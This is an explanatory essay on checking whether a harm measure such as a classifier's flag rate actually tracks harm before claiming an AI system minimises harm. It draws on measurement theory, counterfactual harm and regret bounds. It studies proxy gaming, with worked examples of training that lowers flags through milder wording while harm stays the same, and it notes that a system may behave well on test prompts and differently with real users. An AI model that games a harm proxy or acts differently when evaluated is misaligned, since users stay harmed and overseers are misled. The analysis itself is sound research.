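# Verifying a measure of harm before claiming that a system minimises harm

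## Harm, measures of harm and the claim to minimise it

When developers say that a system minimises harm, they mean that they have chosen the possible behaviour that does least to make people worse off. Developers cannot measure harm directly, so they choose a number to stand for it, such as the count of complaints, the share of outputs that a filter catches or a score that a second model assigns, and they train or design the system to lower that number. Whether harm also falls depends on how closely the number tracks harm. Psychologists and economists studied such questions decades before anyone applied them to software.

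Take a chat assistant that handles a million conversations a month. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each conversation contains one reply. A separate program, a classifier, reads every reply and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. In January it flags 30,000 replies, or 3%. The developer then trains the assistant to produce fewer flagged replies, and in June the classifier flags 10,000, or 1%. The developer announces that the assistant now minimises harm. (The figures are illustrative.)

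In this example, harm is a *construct*, a quantity that a theory defines and that people can only infer from observations. Intelligence and socioeconomic status are also constructs. The flags are a *proxy*, an observable quantity that the developer uses in place of harm. A *policy* is how the assistant would answer every possible message, and training selects one policy out of a great many.

The *measure* is the whole procedure that turns observations into the number. It includes the classifier, how much of each conversation the classifier sees, the score at which it raises a flag, and how replies without a verdict are treated. Two developers who use the same classifier can therefore have different measures. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) kept the same judge model and list of harms and varied only what the judge could observe. On 86 harmless cases,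 the judge raised 6 false alarms under one arrangement and 14 under each of two others. The same experiments counted an undefined verdict as an abstention, separate from a finding of no harm. If the assistant's developer instead counted missing verdicts as findings of no harm, and the classifier timed out on very long replies, training could lower the monthly figure simply by making replies longer.

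The same problem occurs outside AI. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe a Human Rights Watch finding about the UK's Universal Credit benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. Each payment was recorded correctly, but the one-month window produced the wrong monthly income.

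### The inference and its missing premise

The developer's announcement compresses an argument of three lines:

1. The system minimises the measure.
2. The measure follows harm over everything the system might do.
3. So the system minimises harm.

Even if someone proved the first line, that no policy training can reach has a lower share of flagged replies than the one the developer chose, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose training can reach only three policies, and an all-knowing observer could count the replies that actually leave someone worse off.

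| Policy | Flags per million replies | Harmful replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| The original assistant | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| The same advice in milder wording | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A clarifying question before any risky advice | 15,000 | 8,000 |

Training on flags selects the milder wording, which has the lowest figure in the middle column. That policy does the same amount of harm as the original and produces 12,000 more harmful replies a month than asking first. The proof is still correct, but it shows only that the training minimises flags, not harm.

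The measure in the table is still useful for some comparisons. Flags and harm are both lower for the assistant that asks clarifying questions than for the original, so anyone who compared only those two might have concluded that the classifier works. The second line has to cover everything the system might do because a measure can rank one pair of policies correctly and another wrongly, and training may well settle on a policy from the pair it ranks wrongly. Mathematics can determine exactly how closely the measure must follow harm for a guarantee to hold.

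A developer could make the second line true by defining "harm" as flagged replies. Some psychologists of the 1950s took a similar position about mental tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) quotes one of them, Anastasi, who held that to claim a test measures anything beyond its specific criterion "is pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl disagreed, and gave the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition, so it becomes reasonable to ask for further evidence, such as whether the scores also follow friends' ratings of tenseness and are unrelated to social class and career aims.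 Cronbach and Meehl regarded a conclusion drawn from a pattern of such results as ordinary inductive inference.

The same holds for the assistant. Anyone can check the statement "The classifier flagged 1% of replies" against the logs. "The assistant does less harm" is a stronger claim and needs evidence that the logs do not contain. If the developer defines harm as flags, the argument becomes valid again, but its conclusion is no longer about whether anyone is worse off.

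### Three ways for the claim to fail

One possibility is that the system does not pursue the measure. The assistant might keep its flags low on the developer's test prompts and behave differently with real users. This is hard to rule out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists results on how hard it is to verify what a system will do. One is that checking even simple properties of neural networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, is NP-complete, which means that no known method handles every large case in reasonable time. The paper rightly treats training on imperfect proxies as a separate problem, because a complete solution to verification would establish only the first line of the argument. The discussion below therefore assumes that the assistant pursues its measure perfectly.

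The measure may still not track harm. The milder wording in the table is an invented example, but there is a real one in American health care. Programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions use statistical models to choose whom to enrol. Many of these models rank patients by predicted cost of care, assuming that the patients who cost the most need the most help. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, drawing on an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, cost reflects access to care as well as health. If two patients are equally ill, the one with less access to doctors costs less, so even a model that predicted cost perfectly would rank that patient too low.

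Or the developer may never have decided what "harm" means. Suppose a user asks the assistant about the lethal dose of a common painkiller and the assistant refuses to answer. One member of the team thinks the refusal avoided harm, while another thinks it caused harm because the user might be a worried parent who needed to know whether to call an ambulance. The classifier's training labels will match one of these views, perhaps without anyone having decided which. According to *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, from Harvard's engineering school, the people who compare outputs for AI training must balance goals such as accuracy, privacy and avoiding harm, often without clear guidance on which should take priority.

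Hiring more annotators does not remove the difficulty. In *PluriHarms*, a benchmark of human judgements about harm, Li and colleagues (2026) found that annotators disagreed systematically. Traits such as education and experience of toxicity helped to explain the disagreement, as did the interaction between those traits and the content of the prompt. Averaging over many annotators therefore gives a stable value, but that value depends on who the annotators were.

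Better instruments cannot resolve this sort of disagreement, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. US courts use COMPAS scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high score carried the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a score like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach interpret the dispute as a disagreement about what fairness is, conducted in statistical terms that made it hard for the people most affected to take part. An argument over whether a refusal counts as harm could likewise become a statistical dispute that the people most affected can hardly join.

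Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. Even if that is right, a developer can write down the partial definition it used, which Jacobs and Wallach regard as the practical requirement for contested concepts. Critics can then object to the definition itself.

### Reliability and validity

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. For the assistant, such evidence would include a finding that users who received flagged replies ended up worse off more often than users who received unflagged ones. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives similar outputs for similar inputs, perhaps at different times. The developer can test it by running the classifier again on January's million replies and checking whether it flags the same 30,000.

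Low reliability is a warning sign that a measure may be faulty. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably reflected something else. But scores can also vary because the construct itself has changed. If flags double in December because more users are in distress and the assistant is handling them badly, the increase may reflect a real rise in harm.

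High reliability proves much less than people tend to assume. A classifier that contains no randomness gives the same verdict on the same reply every time, so it passes the repeat test perfectly. It may also miss, every time, a calmly worded reply that tells someone to double a dangerous dose, and flag, every time, a reply that quotes a slur in order to explain why it offends. The simplest model of measurement separates the two kinds of error:

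m = h + b + e

Here m is the reading, h the true amount of harm, b a systematic error that is the same on every reading, and e a random error that averages to zero. Jacobs and Wallach use the version without b for a person's height, where the average of many readings from an unbiased ruler converges on the true height. With b in the equation, the average converges on h + b, because repetition averages out e but not b. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges of other models' output, relies on the same distinction between random and systematic error. The distinction matters for such judges because running one five times and taking the majority verdict is an easy way to make its scores steadier without making them any more correct.

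In the table above, the classifier's figure is 10,000 too high for the original assistant and 10,000 too low for the milder wording. If it had been 10,000 too high for all three policies, the classifier would have ranked them correctly. The ranking is wrong because the error differs between policies, and running the classifier again on the same replies would reproduce that error exactly.

Validity is also a matter of degree. No single experiment establishes it, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence relevant to it.

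### Origins of the ideas

An American Psychological Association committee introduced the term "construct validity" while working between 1950 and 1954 to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Researchers usually validated a test by correlating it with an accepted criterion, as when an employer checks an aptitude test against later job performance. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl, who had both sat on the committee, explained how to validate a test when no criterion is fully adequate, as is the case for measures of harm.

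A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements first used to check it, as the thermometer did. Its early users had nothing to check it against except their own sense of hot and cold. The readings matched that sense only roughly, but observers agreed more closely on the readings than on how hot things felt, and the thermometer gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked, and by then nobody treated human sensation as the standard. A harm classifier would have to be shown to be trustworthy in the same way, and agreement with its own training labels is only the first step, equivalent to the thermometer's rough match with people's sense of hot and cold.

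In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart raised a different worry, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to steer by the money supply in the hope of controlling inflation, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper, examines Britain's troubled experience with the approach its monetary authorities adopted in 1971. According to Goodhart's first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), these relationships seemed to break down most severely for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Cronbach and Meehl had asked what a score means, and Goodhart observed that acting on a score can change its meaning, so evidence of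 validity gathered before an assistant is trained may not hold afterwards. The same account calls the law a "throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, so it is a reason to check a measure again after optimisation but does not prove that every target must fail.

Jacobs and Wallach brought the psychologists' tools to algorithmic systems in a paper posted in 2019 and presented at a conference on fairness in 2021. Wallach later extended the approach to generative AI. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four stages: a broad background concept, an explicit "systematized" version of it, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. For the assistant, these would be the everyday idea of harm, a written account of what does and doesn't count as harm, the classifier, and the figure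 of 1%. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) concentrates on the written account, proposing a structured format for it and a worksheet for judging its quality. A developer who goes straight from the everyday idea to a classifier still adopts a definition of harm, but that definition is implicit in the training labels, where users and critics have no practical way to examine it.

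## What counts as harm and why it cannot all be observed

The comparison of three policies for the chat assistant relied on an all-knowing observer who could count the replies that leave someone worse off. Even that observer would need to know what to compare each person's situation with. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three philosophical accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, people suffer harm if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the temporal account, they suffer harm if they are worse off than before. On the non-comparative account, they suffer harm if they are badly off.

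These accounts disagree about ordinary cases. Suppose a patient takes a drug that slows a fatal illness, and a year later is alive but weak and in pain. The patient is worse off than a year ago, which is harm on the temporal account, and badly off, which is harm on the non-comparative account. On the counterfactual account the drug did no harm, because the patient would have died without it. Someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the counterfactual answer, and so does anyone who wants to know what difference a chat assistant makes to its users.

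### The counterfactual account as a formula

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Suppose that a doctor or a program takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome for the person affected is y. The harm done is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have happened instead. The symbol ā stands for a *default action*, the alternative used for comparison, and Y(ā) is the outcome the same person would have had under it. P is the probability of each such outcome, given everything that did happen. U is the person's *utility*, a number for how well off they are. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so a gain counts as zero harm and not as negative harm.

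For example, suppose someone ends up with a utility of 6. Under the default, they would have had 10 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3. The harm is 0.7 × (10 − 6) + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. Reversing the subtraction gives a benefit of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (6 − 4) = 0.6. Richens and colleagues prove that, on average, the change in utility from the default to the chosen action equals the benefit minus the harm.

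Whoever uses the formula chooses the default action, and whether an action counts as harm can depend entirely on that choice. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. She has not harmed him if the default is that people do not hand out golf clubs. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him by not doing so. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a guideline and leaves a patient untreated may harm the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves the patient untreated only fails to help.

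Even with a default in place, someone has to decide which consequences to include. Suppose Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so. A plain comparison implies that Alice did no harm, because Bob would have lost the same things anyway. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by holding Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, which isolates the harm that Alice did directly. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. Here it seems right to include what Eve would have done. Richens and colleagues conclude that whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer until someone specifies which effects count.

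Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a different definition, on which an action is harmful if it actually caused an outcome below some standard of wellbeing. Richens and colleagues object with a case involving a drowning soldier and two enemy sharpshooters. The first will kill the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. As Richens and colleagues read the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the definition allows a comparison with a case in which the officer attempts the rescue and the first sharpshooter does not fire. Under the counterfactual formula, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way.

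A system can minimise harm under this formula by always taking the default action, which does no harm compared with itself. If the default for a chat assistant is to give no reply, an assistant that never replies does zero harm by this measure. Richens and colleagues therefore recommend maximising U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm receives. They applied this to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, and found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and only 2% less effect. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which had not been observed in any trial.

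### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Since half of that 40% recover anyway, the recovery rate is 60% + 20% = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 80%.

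With no treatment as the default, patients fall into four types.

| What would happen to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Dies with or without treatment | 20% | 10% |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of those would have died of the disease, so it harms 10%. This figure depends on the allergy being equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. If only the first group had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm 20%. Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, but treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%.

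### Why a trial cannot tell them apart

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to each of the two treatments and 1,000 to none. Ignoring chance variation, 800 patients recover in each treated group and 500 in the untreated group, so these figures do not distinguish the treatments. The third row of the table describes patients who would recover untreated *and* die if treated. Researchers see each patient in only one of those conditions, so when a treated patient dies, they cannot observe whether that patient would have recovered untreated.

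The trial does limit how many patients the treatment can make worse off, and *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits. If F is the unknown share of patients the treatment makes worse off, then F and the recovery rates together determine the shares it helps and leaves unaffected.

| | Recovers if treated | Dies if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if untreated | 50% − F | F | 50% |
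| Dies if untreated | 30% + F | 20% − F | 50% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so F lies between 0 and 20%. Every value in that range produces exactly the same recovery rates. In general, if p₀ is the share with a good outcome under the default and p₁ the share with a good outcome under the new option,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ F ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial measures the totals more precisely but gives no more information about the four cells inside the table. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, it could be computed from data researchers could in principle collect. Kallus proves that F is identifiable only in degenerate cases, where the outcome under one of the options is certain within practically every group of similar people in which the options differ.

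The same limits apply to software. Suppose the assistant's developer randomly gives users either the old version or the new one, and 98% of each group are well a week later. The average effect is zero, but the new version may have left as many as 2% of its users worse off and an equal number better off. Among a million users, the number made worse off could be anywhere from zero to 20,000.

This also limits what training can achieve. A score computed only from actions and the outcomes that follow them, such as a flag rate or a user rating, has the same average in any two worlds that produce the same data. Richens and colleagues construct pairs of such worlds that differ in which of two actions does more harm, so whichever action scores higher does more harm in one of the worlds. They conclude that every such score can lead to needless harm after some change in how outcomes arise, even if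 the system is then retrained. This holds if there are at least two alternatives to the default action and outcomes matter to the person affected. The proof shows that such changes exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

### Narrowing the range

Researchers can narrow the range by recording *covariates*, facts about each patient from before the treatment. Kallus applies the limits within each group of similar patients and averages the results. Suppose we add an invented blood test to the example, and it divides patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 95% of the first group and 5% of the second recover. Under treatment 2, 80% of each group recover. Recovery in the first group is 15 points lower with treatment, so the treatment harms at least 15% of that group, and at most the 20% who don't recover under it. In the second group the range is 0 to 5%. Averaging the two groups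 gives 7.5% to 12.5%.

Under treatment 1, recovery would be 98% in the first group and 62% in the second. The same calculation gives a range of 0 to 3.5%. A trial can therefore distinguish the two treatments if it records the blood test, but not if it records only recovery. This requires a covariate that predicts very well what would have happened without treatment. A chat assistant's developer may know a user's language and the topic of the conversation, but these probably predict much less about how the user would have fared without a reply.

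*Monotonicity* is an assumption that rules out some types of person. In its simplest form, the assumption is that treatment never turns a recovery into a death, which sets F to zero. This is true of treatment 1 but false of treatment 2, even though the overall recovery rates are the same in both cases. A fall in recovery within some group can refute the assumption, as the fall revealed by the blood test does for treatment 2. But finding no fall does not confirm it, because the treatment may have saved at least as many patients in that group as it killed.

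Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how much a measure of harm can depend on an assumption. They studied programs that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. The program does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. They first assume that an expert who can pick the correct answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, an expert working alone is right in 800, and the shortlist omits the correct answer in 30 of those 800. Under this assumption, the program does harm in exactly those 30 cases, or 3% of the total.

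Nobody can verify that assumption, because it compares two answers by the same expert to the same case under otherwise identical conditions. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker version, that experts are right at least as often with the shorter list. An experiment can test this version, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose the shortlist contains the correct answer in 150 of the 200 cases that the expert gets wrong alone. The harm could then be anywhere from 3%, the figure under the stronger assumption, to 18%, because the shortlist might help the expert in some cases while misleading them in up to 150 others.

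Another common assumption is that people who do well under one treatment tend to do well under the other. This is plausible, since general health affects both outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that it is untestable, because nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person.

### Harm as a fall in expected utility

Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining harm differently. On the *interventionist* definition, a treatment is harmful if people's average utility is lower with it than under the existing standard of care:

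E[U(Y(a))] − E[U(Y(ā))] < 0

Each average involves only one treatment, so a randomised trial can estimate both. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the difference for each treatment above is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. On the interventionist definition, neither treatment is harmful and there is no reason to prefer one to the other. Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. The definition cannot support that preference, because it lets harm to one patient cancel out against an equal benefit to another.

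Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual harm has a worse problem when there are more than two options. Their invented example involves two antibiotic treatments for a group of patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

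| Option | Outcomes among 600 patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 die; 500 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 300 have extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis; 300 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 500 have multidrug-resistant tuberculosis; 100 are cured without side effects |

Sawant and Stensrud consider a doctor who switches to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit the 300 patients they cure and up to 100 more who would have died but instead have resistant tuberculosis. They therefore benefit 300 to 400 patients and harm 200 to 300, so the doctor switches. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also benefit 300 to 400 patients and harm 200 to 300, so the doctor switches again. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm 400 to 500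 of the 600 patients, most of whom would otherwise have had only a latent infection. By following the rule twice, the doctor has ended up with a treatment that is worse, by the same rule, than no treatment.

The circle arises partly because the rule counts people without considering how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. It also arises because the default changes at each step. If the doctor compared every option with no treatment, the number harmed would be zero for no treatment, 200 to 300 for strong antibiotics and 400 to 500 for weak ones, which is a consistent order. The formula of Richens and colleagues also avoids a circle when the default is fixed, because it gives each option a single number. But medicine updates its standard of care, and software developers often compare each release with the previous one. A developer who checked releases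 this way could approve a series of them and end up with an assistant that, compared with the first, harms more people than it helps.

The interventionist definition cannot produce circular rankings, but its ranking depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the options is reversed. All three scales put the outcomes themselves in the same order. A trial can therefore identify interventionist harm only after someone has decided how bad each outcome is.

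### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Statisticians disagree sharply about whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen for low counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. Suppose a third treatment harms nobody but has a recovery rate of 70%. With harm weighted at λ = 2, it scores 0.7, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the third treatment is chosen for its higher score, ten more patients in every hundred die than under treatment 2.

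Gelman and Mikhaeil make the same objection with a thought experiment about two revolvers. One kills the player with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, so anyone forced to play would choose the second. Now suppose that a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts for half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, and that the two guns fire independently. The probability that only the safer gun spares the player is 6/42, which is halved to 3/42. The probability that only the other gun spares the player is 5/42, so the rule recommends the more dangerous gun.

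Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers are reasonable in a different setting. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. If 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those given bail avoid a new arrest, and the outcomes are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might well think it worse for the state to cause an arrest than to fail to prevent one. They also prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that preferences cover everything that could have happened and not just what did. They attribute circles like the tuberculosis one to a particular way of translating those preferences into preferences about actual outcomes. This answers the charge of incoherence well, but the share of people made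 worse off is still as hard to observe as before.

Mueller and Pearl defend the counterfactual view on practical grounds. They argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that data on what people choose for themselves can reveal individual effects that a trial cannot. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients given a drug survive, and so do half of those not given it. The drug might affect nobody, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. Suppose also that in an observational study, of the kind Mueller and Pearl consider, everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. If the drug either saves or kills each person, it killed those who took it and died. It would also have killed those who avoided it and survived, since anyone it could save would have died without it. The drug would then kill everyone, which contradicts the trial, so it cannot be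 saving half the patients and killing the other half.

In a later commentary, Mueller and Pearl gave an example meant to show that the interventionist approach misses harm. In a trial in their invented data, a treatment reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points, and an interventionist who looked only at this average would not notice any harm. Combining the trial with data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment shows that it kills 21% of men, all of whom would have lived without it.

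Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that this comparison lets only one side use the extra data. An interventionist can use the same data to separate men who would choose the treatment from men who would not. The treatment reduces deaths by 70 percentage points in the first group and raises them by 70 points in the second. The second group makes up 30% of the men, so the added deaths amount to 70% of 30%, which is the same 21% of all men. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, when the two sources of data can be properly combined, one analysis detects harm exactly when the other does.

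Their result weakens the claim that detecting harm requires counterfactual reasoning, but it does not show that the two definitions are equivalent. "Detecting" harm here means ruling out zero harm from the data. The basic trial of treatment 2 does not do this, since the range of harm consistent with its data starts at zero. Neither analysis would detect the 10% of patients whom that treatment kills and who would otherwise have lived. People who care about those patients still have a reason to use the counterfactual definition, but they have to accept a range of possible values or an untestable assumption.

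### Suffering, delay and diffuse harm

Even the outcome that did happen may go unobserved. A doctor can measure a fever but learns about pain mainly from what the patient says. Two people in equal pain may describe it differently, and some will not mention it. A chat assistant's logs contain even less evidence of harm, because users who follow bad advice have usually left the conversation by the time they suffer for it. If distressed users are less likely to complain, complaints may fall as suffering rises.

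Harm can also occur after the measurement ends. The tuberculosis example records outcomes at one year, when most untreated patients still have only a latent infection. Some of those infections will become active later, so a ten-year study might rank the three options differently. Similarly, a reply that encourages an unbalanced diet could look harmless for months.

Other harms are spread so thinly across many people that no one can identify a single case. Suppose an assistant's advice raises the yearly risk of some illness from 1.0% to 1.1% among 200,000 users. About 2,200 of them would fall ill each year instead of 2,000, but no doctor could tell which 200 would otherwise have stayed well. A large randomised comparison might reveal the increase, but it would probably miss it if it followed users for only a week.

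Anyone checking a measure of harm first has to define the harm it is supposed to match. The definition needs a default action, a scale for how well off people are, a period over which to count consequences, and a rule for whether benefits to some people offset harm to others. It can be partial, and may have to be, but it has to settle the cases used in the check. For example, a parent asks about a painkiller overdose and receives a refusal that the classifier does not flag. If the default is that the parent had no assistant to ask, the refusal probably made no difference, and the classifier was right. But if the default is the answer a competent pharmacist would have given, the parent is worse off and the classifier missed a harmful reply. Two auditors with different defaults could therefore read the same logs correctly and report different error rates for the same classifier.

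## What a measure must satisfy for the guarantee to hold

Even after a developer has defined harm, the claim that an assistant minimises it depends on an assumption about the measure, and mathematics can show how strong that assumption has to be. Let H(π) be the expected harm of a policy π and M(π) its measured harm, both in harmful replies per million. Training on the measure produces, at best, the policy with the lowest M. The *regret* of that policy is its expected harm minus the lowest expected harm of any available policy. A *guarantee* is a claim, with stated conditions, that the regret is below some limit.

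### A limit on the regret

Suppose that M and H differ by at most e for every available policy. (Here e limits the whole error, systematic and random together.) Let π_M be the policy with the lowest measured harm and π_H the policy with the lowest actual harm. Then:

1. H(π_M) ≤ M(π_M) + e, because the measure is off by at most e for π_M.
2. M(π_M) ≤ M(π_H), because no policy has a lower reading than π_M.
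3. M(π_H) ≤ H(π_H) + e, because the measure is off by at most e for π_H.

Together these lines give H(π_M) ≤ H(π_H) + 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. The bound is 2e rather than e because the measure can overstate the harm of one policy by up to e and understate the harm of another by up to e. If e is 1,000, a policy with 8,000 harmful replies per million could have a reading of 9,000 while one with 9,900 has a reading of 8,900, and training would select the worse policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses similar reasoning for reward functions, the scores that a system in training tries to raise. It first limits how far two reward functions can differ in their assessment of any policy, then derives a limit on the regret.

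The last column gives the classifier's error for each of the three assistants compared earlier.

| Policy | M | H | M − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assistant | 30,000 | 20,000 | +10,000 |
| The same advice in milder wording | 10,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |
| A clarifying question before any risky advice | 15,000 | 8,000 | +7,000 |

The largest error, e, is 10,000, so the regret is at most 20,000. This bound is true but useless, since even the worst of the three policies has a regret of 12,000. If e were below 6,000, which is half the gap between the best policy and the other two, training on flags would be guaranteed to select the clarifying question.

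The guarantee depends on limiting the measure's error for every available policy. Suppose the developer checks only the original assistant and the one that asks clarifying questions. The classifier reads 10,000 too high for the first and 7,000 too high for the second, so the developer subtracts 8,500 from every reading. The remaining error is 1,500 in each case, and the formula seems to limit regret to 3,000. But the corrected reading for the milder wording is 1,500, the lowest of the three, so training selects that policy. The regret is 12,000, four times the apparent limit. The algebra is correct, but the developer applied it without checking the classifier's error for the milder wording.

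### Errors that understate harm

Errors in the two directions are not equally dangerous. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, studied programs that must choose a policy using a fixed set of past data, and proved a sharper limit. Rewritten for harm and simplified, it is

regret ≤ (lowest M − lowest H) + largest value of (H − M) over all policies

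The term in the first brackets is small whenever there is a good policy whose harm the measure does not greatly overstate. The remaining term is the largest understatement of harm for any policy. For the three assistants, the sum is (10,000 − 8,000) + 10,000 = 12,000, which equals the regret. The classifier's overstatement of the original assistant's harm does not affect the sum. Even if the classifier flagged 300,000 of that assistant's replies, training would still select the milder wording.

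Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have far more policies than data, and that few of the policies are good. Some bad policies will therefore look much better than they are, and a program that simply chooses the policy with the best estimate will tend to choose one of them. They recommend pessimism, which means that the developer sets a limit u(π) on how wrong the measure might be for each policy π, then chooses the policy with the lowest M(π) + u(π). The regret is then at most 2u(π_H), and uncertainty about bad policies does not affect this bound.

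Suppose the developer sets u at 10,000 for the original assistant, 7,000 for the clarifying question and 20,000 for the milder wording, which nobody has examined. The totals are 40,000, 22,000 and 30,000, so the developer chooses the clarifying question. The method still needs a valid limit for every policy, because if the developer had optimistically set u at 3,000 for the milder wording, its total would have been 13,000 and the developer would have chosen it again. Pessimism also means that the developer will pass over an excellent policy if nobody has examined it.

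### Ranking policies in the right order

A developer who only wants to choose the best policy does not need accurate readings. It may be enough that the measure never ranks two policies in the opposite order from harm, which means that there is no pair π and π′ with

M(π) < M(π′) and H(π) > H(π′)

If this condition holds and a single policy has the lowest reading, that policy also does the least harm. A classifier that reports three times the true harm for every policy meets the condition, however large its errors. But a measure with a small e can fail it by ranking two policies with similar harms in the wrong order.

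In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy can meet this condition, and called a proxy that does *unhackable*. Because a tie does not count as a reversal, a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable. Such a proxy is useless, and they called it *trivial*.

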